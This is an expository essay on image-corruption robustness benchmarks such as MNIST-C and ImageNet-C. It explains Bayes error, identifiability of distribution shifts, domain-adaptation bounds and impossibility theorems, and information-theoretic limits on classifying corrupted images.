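# Learnable distribution shifts and the limits of image corruption in robustness benchmarks

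## What a corruption benchmark measures, and what learnable means

A corruption benchmark tests image classifiers on damaged pictures. Its designers apply defined changes such as noise, blur or fog to a standard set of labelled test images, keep the original labels, and count how many images each model still classifies correctly. Researchers use the counts to rank network designs and training methods by robustness, meaning how well a model maintains its accuracy on images unlike its training images.

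Suppose a model scores 12% on a corrupted test with ten equally frequent classes, where guessing scores 10%. The corruption may have removed nearly all the information about the class from the images, so that no model could do much better. The images may still contain that information, but in a form that the model could not have learned to use from its training data. Or the images and the training data may both have been sufficient, and the model used them poorly. The score reflects a failure of the method only in this last case, and the score alone does not show which case applies.

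Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, report a similar score, along with enough other measurements to interpret it. MNIST-C applies 15 corruptions to the test set of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. On brightened digits, a network trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes computed to fool a classifier) scored 10.36%. A plain network trained only on undamaged digits scored 97.32% on the same images, and 99.33% after further training on brightened ones. The brightened images therefore kept the information needed to classify them, and training on undamaged digits was enough to learn how to use it, so the 10.36% does count against the attack-resistant network. Earlier work had found that one network of this kind resists attacks by thresholding pixel values near the middle of the range, which works because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white.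 Brightening presumably pushes the black background towards or over the threshold, which would explain the low score.

Most benchmark scores come without that much context, and reading them takes some definitions.

### Shifts and corruptions

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on (the source) and the data it is tested on (the target). Source examples are usually written as draws from a joint distribution $p_S(x,y)$ over images $x$ and labels $y$, and target examples as draws from another, $p_T(x,y)$. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label for a given $x$ as random rather than as a function of $x$. This is necessary for corrupted images because the same badly blurred image can be a 4 in some cases and a 9 in others.

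The source and target distributions each split into how often each image occurs, $p(x)$, and the labelling rule, $p(y \mid x)$, which gives how likely each label is for a given image. Under covariate shift, the images change but the labelling rule stays the same: $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ while $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a model that learns to classify cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the images within each class stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Under concept shift, the labelling rule itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspapers, whose location determines which stories are local news and which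 are world news, so the same article can need a different label in another town.

A corruption is a defined change to an image, such as noise, blur or occlusion, that doesn't change the correct label. Its severity is how strongly the designer applies it, often on a scale of 1 to 5. A slight tilt counts as a corruption for handwritten digits, but a half-turn does not, because most people will read an upside-down 6 as a 9. Mu and Gilmer designed MNIST-C on the principle that a person should still perceive the original label, and they checked this by inspecting the images.

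Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, treat corruption benchmarks as covariate shift by design. That is mostly right, and there is no label shift, because each corrupted copy of a test set contains the same pictures with the same labels. But covariate shift requires the source and corrupted data to have the same labelling rule at each $x$, and a heavily corrupted image may never occur in the source data. For such an image, we can only stipulate that the rule is the same, because source data cannot confirm it.

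### Bayes error and excess error

Chance accuracy, the accuracy of guessing, is 10% with ten equally frequent classes and 0.1% with a thousand. The opposite limit is the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier $h$ could reach on a given distribution, however it came by its rule:

$$\mathrm{Err}^* = \inf_h \; \mathbb{P}\,(h(x) \neq y).$$

If 70 of every 100 images that look exactly like a given image show a cat and 30 show a dog, the best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error rate averaged over all images. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) value it in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* because it separates "a deficiency of the current model from the inherent difficulty of the task".

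Bayes error is a property of a distribution, so corrupted images have their own. It is easy to confuse with people's uncertainty about the labels. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, discuss CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that its makers collected by class name and then shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. Later annotators saw only the shrunken versions, which made their labels less certain. When researchers used the spread of those labels to estimate the Bayes error, the result was higher than the test error of an existing neural network. A classifier can beat the true Bayes error only by luck of the sample, so the annotators' uncertainty had overstated it.

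Whatever error a model makes beyond the Bayes error is its excess error:

$$\mathrm{Err}(h) = \mathrm{Err}^* + \big(\mathrm{Err}(h) - \mathrm{Err}^*\big).$$

*On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) further divides the excess into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the gap between the Bayes error and the error of the best classifier in a given family, such as all networks of a given design. Estimation error is the gap between the best classifier's error and that of the classifier actually chosen. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) argues that the excess is the better measure of a model because it is the part of the error that learning can reduce.

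The model with 12% accuracy has an error of 88%. If the Bayes error of its test is 87%, the excess is one point and the model is close to the best possible. If the Bayes error is 1%, the excess is 87 points. We can't tell which is true from this score alone, but a good score by any other model would show that the Bayes error is low, because any classifier's error is an upper bound on the Bayes error, apart from sampling noise. For the brightened digits, one network's accuracy of 99.33% means the Bayes error is at most about 0.67%, so the hardened network, with an error of 89.64%, has an excess of at least 88.97 points. Low scores don't show that the Bayes error is high, since even if a hundred models all score 12%, another might score 95%.

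### Solvable and identifiable

The textbook split of error assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Under a shift they do not, so part of the excess error may come from a lack of information about the target rather than a fault in the learner.

A task is therefore learnable, for a learner with stated data and assumptions, when it meets two conditions. The corrupted task must be solvable, meaning that its Bayes error is well below the error of guessing. The shift must also be identifiable, meaning that the learner's data and assumptions are enough to determine how to classify target images.

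Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a task is identifiable but unsolvable if the corruption replaces every test image with pure random noise. The Bayes error on ten balanced classes is then 90%, the same as guessing. Even with a million labelled noise images, or a full description of the corruption, a learner could do no better.

Now leave every image intact and shuffle the ten class names by a secret rule, so that a 3 counts as a 7 and so on. The images carry exactly as much information as before, and someone who knew the shuffle would make no more errors than on the original test. But there are 3,628,800 ways to match ten names to ten classes, and the images look the same under all of them. *Environment and Distribution Shift* has the two-class version, in which all cats become dogs and all dogs cats. A learner with labelled source images and unlabelled target images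 cannot distinguish that from no shift at all. The task is solvable and unidentifiable. (By the definition above, a shuffle of labels is no corruption. It is useful here because it removes no information from the image.)

A model that already classifies the original images correctly could recover the shuffle from one labelled target image per class. Whether a shift can be identified therefore depends on the data the learner gets as well as on the shift itself, and the same shift can be impossible to identify with some data and trivial with other data.

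With labelled source images alone, anything a model can learn about the target depends on assumptions about how the target relates to the source. Unlabelled target images show what the new inputs look like, but assumptions are still needed. For this setting, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) defines the labels as identifiable if the source distribution, the distribution of target images and a set of assumptions together suffice to recover $p(y \mid x)$ for every $x$ that occurs in the target. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even measuring an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy without target labels requires the labelling rule to be uniquely determined.

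Some familiar assumptions do determine how to classify the target. Under covariate shift, if every target image could also have occurred in the source data, the learner can use the source rule unchanged. Under label shift, the mixture of target images determines the new class frequencies, provided that no class's image distribution is a weighted mixture of the other classes' distributions, which is one of the conditions in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025). *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) recovers the target rule from unlabelled target images and labelled data from enough source domains, assuming that only a few parameters vary between domains. Without such assumptions, there are cases, such as one in *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), where no amount of labelled source data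 and unlabelled target data determines how to classify the target.

It is much easier to tell whether training data identify a task when they include labelled examples from the target distribution. One MNIST-C corruption replaces each digit with its detected edges. The plain network scored 67.17% on these outlines after training on undamaged digits, 73.98% after training on 30 other corruptions as well, and 99.11% after training on labelled outlines. The last score shows that the task is solvable with labelled outlines. It is harder to say whether undamaged digits alone identify it. One network's low score cannot prove that the data were insufficient, and people seem to read outlined digits without being taught, although they have seen a lifetime of other images.

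### ImageNet-C

The standard corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 corruptions:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
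| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption also varies from image to image, so no two photographs have the same fog. Researchers can use four more corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter, to tune a method without using the test corruptions.

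Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on ImageNet, on other datasets and with other distortions, but discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well models handle new ones. They argue that people do this easily, for example when they see a new Instagram filter. The usual protocol also requires a model to classify each image separately, without adapting to the other images in the same corrupted copy of the test set.

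For scoring, let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages the result over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

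A lower mCE is better. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and random guessing would score about 129%. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scores 76.7%. Schneider and colleagues lowered this to 62.2% by recomputing some of the network's internal averages and variances from the unlabelled images of each altered copy. The images and the learned weights were the same in both runs, so an mCE depends on the data a method had as well as on the method itself.

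Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because harder corruptions would otherwise add more to the total. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet gets 56.5% of images wrong under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise. But AlexNet's error is the sum of Bayes error and excess error, and the division does not separate them. The 92.3% could be high because impulse noise destroys the image or because AlexNet handles noise badly. A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, but this does not remove the Bayes error on the corrupted images.

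How much this matters depends on the severity levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a range of them because corruptions occur at different intensities in the world. Next to a photograph of a frog under five strengths of impulse noise, they write that the corruptions "can range from negligible to pulverizing", and they count this as a merit because it makes the assessment comprehensive. They describe no procedure for choosing the levels and report no human accuracy on the 75 copies, a gap that later benchmark designers have tried to fill.

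When a corruption destroys most of the information needed to classify an image, dividing a model's error by AlexNet's understates the model's improvement. Suppose a new model's error is 5 points above the Bayes error and AlexNet's is 10 points above it. If the Bayes error on the corrupted images is zero, the new model's corruption error is 5/10, or 50%. If the Bayes error is 80%, the corruption error is 85/90, or 94%, even though the new model still makes half as many avoidable mistakes as AlexNet.

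## Theory: shifts that a learner's data cannot reveal

A proof of a few lines shows that a solvable task can be unidentifiable. Much of the theory of learning under distribution shift is about when this proof applies and which extra assumptions make it fail.

### Two problems that look the same

Suppose a learner receives labelled source images and unlabelled target images and must then classify new target images, a task known as unsupervised domain adaptation. Consider two possible target problems, A and B. They have the same source data and the same target images, but their correct labels follow different rules, $f_A$ and $f_B$, which disagree on a share $D$ of the target images. Wherever the rules disagree, a classifier $h$ can match at most one of them, so

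$$\mathrm{Err}_A(h) + \mathrm{Err}_B(h) \geq D.$$

The learner's data look the same in both problems, so the learner produces the same classifier in both. (If it makes random choices, it produces each classifier with the same probability in both, and the inequality holds on average.) At least one of the two errors is therefore $D/2$ or more. With two classes and rules that disagree everywhere, $D = 1$, and a learner with an error of 2% on A has an error of 98% on B. More data of the same kind would not help, because the argument holds for samples of any size.

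The example with swapped cat and dog labels has $D = 1$. A learner that applies its source classifier to the target does well if the labels are unchanged (problem A) and gets nearly everything wrong if they are swapped (problem B). Almost anyone would still apply the source classifier, but they would be assuming that the labelling rule has stayed the same.

Covariate shift is exactly this assumption. It rules out the swap, but it does not help with images from a region that the source never covered. Suppose the source consists of daylight photographs and the target consists of thermal images. In problem A, the usual labels are correct for every image. In problem B, they are correct for every daylight photograph, but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped for thermal images. Each problem has one labelling rule for all images, so both satisfy covariate shift. The source data contain no thermal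 images, so they cannot distinguish the two problems, and $D$ is again 1.

Problem B is perverse, and a model that has learned the shape of a cat's ears from photographs may well find them in a thermal image. But using them to classify the image assumes that shape is related to class in the same way in both kinds of picture. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a guarantee requires covariate shift and either overlap between the source and target inputs or a labelling rule with a known parametric form.

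### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that shows where the missing information enters. It applies to two-class problems and to a learner that chooses its classifier from a fixed family $\mathcal{H}$. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}_T(h) \leq \mathrm{Err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

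The middle term contains the divergence between the domains,

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\, \mathbb{P}_S(h(x) \neq h'(x)) - \mathbb{P}_T(h(x) \neq h'(x)) \,\big|.$$

To compute it, take any two classifiers in the family, compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images, and find the pair with the largest gap. The last term is the error of the best shared classifier, adding up its errors on both domains:

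$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\mathrm{Err}_S(h) + \mathrm{Err}_T(h)\big].$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice, with $h^*$ as the best shared classifier. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. This disagreement rate exceeds the one on the source by at most half the divergence, by the definition of the divergence. The two classifiers can disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\mathrm{Err}_S(h) + \mathrm{Err}_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

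A learner can estimate the source error from its labelled images, and it needs only unlabelled images to estimate the divergence. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels. The two cat-and-dog problems have the same source error and the same divergence, which is zero. They differ only in $\lambda$, which is close to 0 if the labels are unchanged and equal to 1 if they are swapped.

### Impossibility theorems

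The bound holds even for a learner that ignores the target images, so a better method might not need every term in it to be small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the unlabelled source and target distributions are similar (a small divergence), that one classifier in the family does well on both domains (a small $\lambda$), and covariate shift. The bound shows that the first two together suffice. The theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

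Both proofs construct a pair of indistinguishable problems. They use points on the line from 0 to 1 in place of images, and the classifiers are thresholds, which assign the label 1 to every point left of a cut-off and 0 to the rest.

An example shows that similar distributions and covariate shift are not enough. Suppose evenly spaced points on a line alternate between the source and the target, and all source points have the label 0. With a million points in each domain, the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one in a million, so the divergence is almost zero. Because no point belongs to both domains, covariate shift holds whether the target points are all labeled 0 or all labeled 1. If they are all labeled 1, no threshold does well on both domains. Assuming that $\lambda$ is small would exclude that case.

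The proof that a good shared classifier and covariate shift are not enough needs a more elaborate source. The source is spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1, and its points are labelled 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are labelled 0. The whole target lies between 0.99 and 1, where source and target points alternate as before. If the target labels are all 1, the classifier that always answers 1 is wrong on 2% of the source and none of the target. If the target labels are all 0, the classifier that answers 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it is wrong on 1% of the source and none of the target. Each case has a different good shared classifier, and the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

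In each construction, for every learner and sample size, some labelling that meets the assumptions gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

Images behave much like the alternating points. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when the set of possible inputs is far larger than either sample, the same input is unlikely to appear in both. Two photographs almost never match in every pixel, so the covariate shift assumption, taken literally, hardly constrains the labels. A learner therefore has to assume something about images that are similar but not identical.

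### Reweighting

A popular remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to source examples from regions where target images are common, and then train as usual. In the construction with the target between 0.99 and 1, ordinary training picks the threshold at 0.97, which has the lowest source error, and so labels every target point 0. Reweighting moves nearly all the weight to the source points beyond 0.99, which have the label 1, so the learner labels every target point 1.

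Reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0, and the learner has the same data in both cases. The first harmful example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues flips the labels of points that the source also covers, which violates the covariate shift assumption. With alternating points, the assumption holds, and reweighting still does the same damage.

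Standard reweighting multiplies each source example by the ratio of its target probability to its source probability. This can't work where the source has no examples. Johansson and colleagues consider such gaps typical of high-dimensional problems, and note that even without gaps, the weights can make estimates vary widely from sample to sample.

### Why alignment leaves the last term

Since a learner can measure the divergence without labels, many methods are designed to reduce it. They train a network to compute features whose distribution is the same for source and target images, and train a classifier on those features with the source labels. Schneider and colleagues used a mild version of this idea on ImageNet-C when they recomputed a network's internal averages and variances on the corrupted images.

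Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a small example in which alignment makes an easy problem unsolvable. The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with the label 1 in its right half. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with the label 1 in its left half. The rule "1 between −1/2 and 3/2, otherwise 0" is correct in both domains, so $\lambda = 0$ for any family that contains it. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both uniform between 0 and 1, which reduces the divergence to zero. But source points now have the label 1 above 1/2 and target points have it below 1/2, so any classifier of the shifted points is wrong about each point in exactly one of the domains. Its two errors sum to 1, so $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.

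A different alignment would have worked. Reflecting the target, by sending each $x$ to $2 - x$, also makes it uniform between 0 and 1, but now its labels match those of the source. Both alignments give zero divergence and permit zero source error, so we could tell which one is right only from target labels. Alignment therefore cannot remove $\lambda$ from the bound. It can make the measurable terms arbitrarily small, but $\lambda$, now defined for classifiers that work on the new features, may grow undetected.

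Differences in class frequencies between the source and the target cause further errors. Suppose half the source images show cats but 90% of the target images do. A classifier that is perfect on the source labels half the source images "cat". If the features have the same distribution in both domains, it also labels half the target images "cat", so it must be wrong on at least 40% of them. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states a general lower bound of this kind, which grows with the difference between the class frequencies. A complete corrupted copy of a test set has the same class frequencies as the original, so this problem does not arise there. But alignment can fail even when the class frequencies match, as in the example with the two intervals.

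### How much data is enough

Some assumptions are enough to determine how to classify the target, but only if the learner has an enormous sample. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) assumes covariate shift and that every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. It also assumes that the learner knows a very simple family of classifiers, one of which classifies the target perfectly. The family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, is 1. With labelled target examples, a learner could find a good classifier in such a family from a sample whose size does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

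Without target labels the required sample grows with that number. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. For every finite set $X$ of inputs there is a family with VC dimension 1 for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\epsilon + \delta < 1/2$, if the numbers $s$ of labelled source examples and $t$ of unlabelled target examples satisfy

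$$s + t < \sqrt{(1 - 2(\epsilon + \delta))\,|X|}.$$

With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, a set of a million inputs requires at least 775 examples. There are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, about $10^{236}$, and for a set of that size the same formula requires more than $10^{117}$ examples. Handwritten digits fill only a tiny part of that space, so this figure does not predict how many examples they need. The theorem also guarantees only that some simple family is this hard to learn with. Still, the theorem shows that full coverage and a simple correct rule are not enough to keep the sample size reasonable.

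The learner's family of classifiers contains one that is perfect on the target, but perhaps none that is good on the source. Several classifiers may then fit the source equally badly, and the learner cannot choose between them without knowing where the target images lie. The square root probably comes from the birthday problem, since two samples from a set of $|X|$ inputs rarely share an input until their sizes approach $\sqrt{|X|}$.

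If the family instead contains a perfect classifier for the source, the problem nearly disappears. When every input is at least $C$ times as probable in the source as in the target, $\mathrm{Err}_T(h) \leq \mathrm{Err}_S(h)/C$. With $C = 1/2$, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%, and the learner needs no target data. The guarantee is of little use if the source error cannot come close to zero.

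Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which an algorithm nearly matches the lower bound and most of its large sample can be unlabelled target images. Urner (2013) concludes in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* that reweighting in general needs unrealistically large samples.

### Data that keep changing

Everything above concerns a single shift from one distribution to another. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) studies sequences of inputs $X_1, X_2, \dots$ that can change in any way, with labels given by a fixed, unknown function. The learner receives the labels of the first $n$ inputs and has to predict the rest. Hanneke calls a learner universally consistent for a sequence if its long-run average error goes to zero as $n$ grows, for every labelling function.

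For some sequences, no learner can do this. If the $t$-th input is the number $t$, every input is new, the first $n$ labels do not determine any later label, and the two-problem argument applies at every step. Learning is possible when, roughly, the share of time the sequence spends in a set of inputs goes to zero as the set shrinks to nothing. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, as does a sequence that alternates forever between clean and noisy images.

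Hanneke then looks for an "optimistically universal" learner, one that succeeds on every sequence on which success is possible. No learner that stops changing after the $n$ labelled examples can do this, but one that keeps updating on the unlabelled test inputs can. Updating on the test inputs does not make any more sequences learnable, but it allows one method to handle all the learnable sequences, which would otherwise need different methods.

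Test-time adaptation has the same form, so the result is attractive for it, but the guarantee applies only in the limit as the labelled part of the sequence grows. If a sequence switches once from clean to noisy images, a long enough labelled part will include noisy images. The theorem gives no guarantee for a model whose labels all date from before the switch. The learner also cannot check in advance whether a sequence is learnable, since Hanneke shows that no statistical test can reliably decide this from the data.

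### Declining to predict

A learner that cannot rule out a dangerous shift might at least refuse to answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples, and let it either reject the test set or accept it and return a classifier. They set two requirements:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has a test error of at most $\epsilon$, with high probability.
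- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts, with high probability.

They assume nothing about how the test inputs are distributed.

One of their methods checks directly for inputs like the thermal images. It works for classifiers that split the inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. The training data narrow down the boundary's position but leave several candidates, which classify some inputs differently. The learner accepts if only a few test inputs are among these, since the choice of candidate then matters little, and rejects if many are. For other families of classifiers, the learner compares averages, variances and similar statistics of the training and test inputs, and rejects if they differ too much.

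The safety requires more computing time. Known algorithms for ordinary learning of one classical family, the monotone functions of $d$ bits, take time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt{d}}$, while any learner that meets the two requirements needs time exponential in $d$.

Soundness also depends on the assumption that one function from a known family gives the right labels in both training and testing. If no such function exists, the test error can include a multiple of $\lambda$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. For example, if the labels for cats and dogs are swapped at test time, the images stay the same, so no test of the images can detect the change. The learner has to accept them and then gets nearly all of them wrong.

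However, a learner can meet both requirements while rejecting harmless shifts, because it only has to accept when nothing has changed. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) includes a stricter requirement for a related task, in which a learner that checks whether its training inputs follow an assumed distribution must also accept moderately small departures from it. A learner can also abstain on single images. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes one such method, Rejectron, which returns a classifier and a set of inputs to use it on, and abstains on all others. The usual ImageNet-C score does not reward rejecting a shift or abstaining on an image, since it counts wrong answers over all the images and does not allow refusals.

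### What can rule out the second problem

These are worst cases, and no one expects to meet a world in which cats and dogs trade places in thermal images. Models often do work on images unlike their training data, as the plain network in MNIST-C did on brightened digits. The theorems are compatible with such successes, but they imply that each one depends on something beyond the source labels and the unlabelled target images. It is usually possible to identify what that is.

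In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) assume a known probability distribution over problems and measure a learner's average error, instead of requiring it to do well on every possible problem. The best learner then gives each target image the most probable label given the data. If labels are swapped in 1% of problems, this learner keeps the usual labels and has an average error of 1%, ignoring other mistakes. If they are swapped in half the problems, its average error is 50%, and more data of the same kind will not lower it.

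Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty as the average entropy $U$ of the target labels given the learner's data. With two classes and entropy in bits, every learner's average error is at least $U^2/4 + (e^*)^2$, where $e^*$ is the error of the best learner. In the fifty-fifty case $U = 1$ and $e^* = 1/2$, so the bound is 1/2, which equals the actual average error. The average-case view therefore answers the objection only if there are grounds for thinking that the bad problems are rare. The learner's data cannot supply those grounds, because the data look the same in both problems.

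Knowledge of the corruption changes a different premise, that both problems produce the same data. A learner that knows which noise or blur the designer applied can apply it to its own labelled source images to get labelled target images. Partial knowledge may also be enough. If the learner knows that the corruption is a blur but not how wide, it can estimate the width from unlabelled target images. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner can correct changes that follow a known parametric family. The rules of ImageNet-C discourage using knowledge of the corruption in this way.

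Structural assumptions rule out one of the two problems without changing the data. Under covariate shift with full coverage, for example, there are no uncovered images on which a rule could swap the labels. The cluster assumption, as *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) states it, is that images with the same label lie together and sparsely populated regions separate the classes. This rules out target points labelled 1 alternating with source points labelled 0, but not swapped labels on thermal images, which lie far from any photograph.

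Even when a structural assumption holds, the guarantee it supports can be weak. Ben-David reports an error bound for a learner that gives each target point the label of the nearest source point, assuming covariate shift, sufficient coverage and a version of the cluster assumption. One term of the bound shrinks as $m^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of source examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions. For raw images of 784 pixels, halving that term requires $2^{785}$ times as many examples. Real images presumably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but this is a further assumption.

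Like knowledge of the corruption, a few target labels make the two problems produce different data. Suppose the learner's source classifier is right on 98% of target images if the labels are unchanged and on 2% if they are swapped. The learner can then identify the right problem with 98% probability from a single labelled target image, and with about 99.9% probability from a majority vote over three. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists seven hardness results, and the five that include an impossibility all concern learners without target labels.

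Less tidy shifts need more labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted error, with weight $\alpha$ on labelled target examples and $1-\alpha$ on source examples. The weighted error differs from the target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda\big).$$

A larger $\alpha$ therefore reduces the harm from both the divergence and $\lambda$, but it makes the learner depend more on a small and noisy sample. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) covers learners with and without target labels using a single quantity, the largest target error among classifiers whose source error is below a given level. Source data are enough if this quantity is small, but if it is large, the learner needs target labels to rule out classifiers that are good only on the source. Target labels can do this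 as long as the corrupted images still differ from class to class.

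## Theory: how corruption removes the information needed to classify

Labelled examples of corrupted images do not help if the corruption has made the classes look alike. Information theory gives an upper bound on how well any classifier can do in that case, whatever its design or training.

### The data processing inequality

The mutual information $I(y;x)$ between labels and images measures how much, on average, an image reduces uncertainty about its label. With $K$ equally frequent classes, the uncertainty before seeing the image is $\log_2 K$ bits, or 4 bits for 16 classes. For 16 classes, the mutual information is therefore 4 bits if every image determines its class, and zero if the distribution of images is the same for every class.

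A corruption turns a clean image $x$ into a corrupted image $z$. If it does so without reference to the label, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(y;z) \leq I(y;x).$$

Once the clean image $x$ is known, the corrupted image $z$ adds no information about the label $y$, so the pair $(x, z)$ contains exactly $I(y;x)$ of information about the label. The pair also contains at least as much information about the label as $z$ alone, so $I(y;z) \le I(y;x)$.

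The condition about the label matters because noise that depends on the label can reveal the class. For example, if a script used the class number as the random seed for its noise, every cat image would get the same noise pattern, and a classifier could identify the class from that pattern alone.

Processing the images cannot lower the Bayes error either. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove this for two classes in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, but the reason applies to any number of classes. Someone with the clean image can always corrupt it and then use the best classifier for corrupted images, so the best classifier for clean images does at least as well.

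Denoising and sharpening are also forms of processing, so they cannot restore information that a corruption has removed. A denoiser may add a convincing ear to a blurred cat, but it can only base the ear on the blurred image and on what it learned from other images.

### Fano's bound

Fano's inequality turns a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. For $K$ equally likely classes and mutual information $I$ in bits, every classifier satisfies

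$$\mathrm{Err} \geq 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 K}.$$

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the bound by comparing the initial uncertainty, $\log_2 K$, with the information revealed. The error can be small only if the two are close. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for uncertainty about whether the classifier's answer is right, which is at most one bit.

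If a corruption leaves only one bit of information about which of 16 classes an image belongs to, the error rate is at least $1 - 2/4$, or 50%. With 1,000 classes and the same one bit, the bound is about 80%. With two classes, this form of the bound never exceeds zero, so it is useless.

The amount of information left after corruption does not alone determine the Bayes error, which can be much higher than the bound. Suppose the one remaining bit tells which half of the 16 classes an image belongs to. The best classifier has to guess among eight classes and is wrong 87.5% of the time. One bit also remains if each corrupted image points to a single class that is correct 48.8% of the time, with the other 15 classes equally likely otherwise, but the error is then 51.2%.

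To use the bound, we need an upper limit on the mutual information, which can be derived for some corruptions. Suppose a designer adds Gaussian noise to a 28 by 28 image, with a standard deviation $r$ times that of the pixel values. Each noisy pixel then carries at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 1/r^2)$ bits about the clean image, by a standard result on noisy channels. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the whole image carries at most 784 times as much. At $r = 24$ the total is just under one bit, so no classifier can get more than half of the images right in a 16-class task.

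For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the same calculation gives a guarantee only at $r = 330$. Photographs presumably become impossible to classify at far weaker noise. The guarantee is weak because the calculation includes all the information the noisy pixels contain about the picture, most of which is unrelated to the class.

### Reversible corruptions

*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that an invertible transformation of the images leaves the Bayes error unchanged. This also follows from the argument about processing, because neither applying the transformation nor undoing it can lower the Bayes error.

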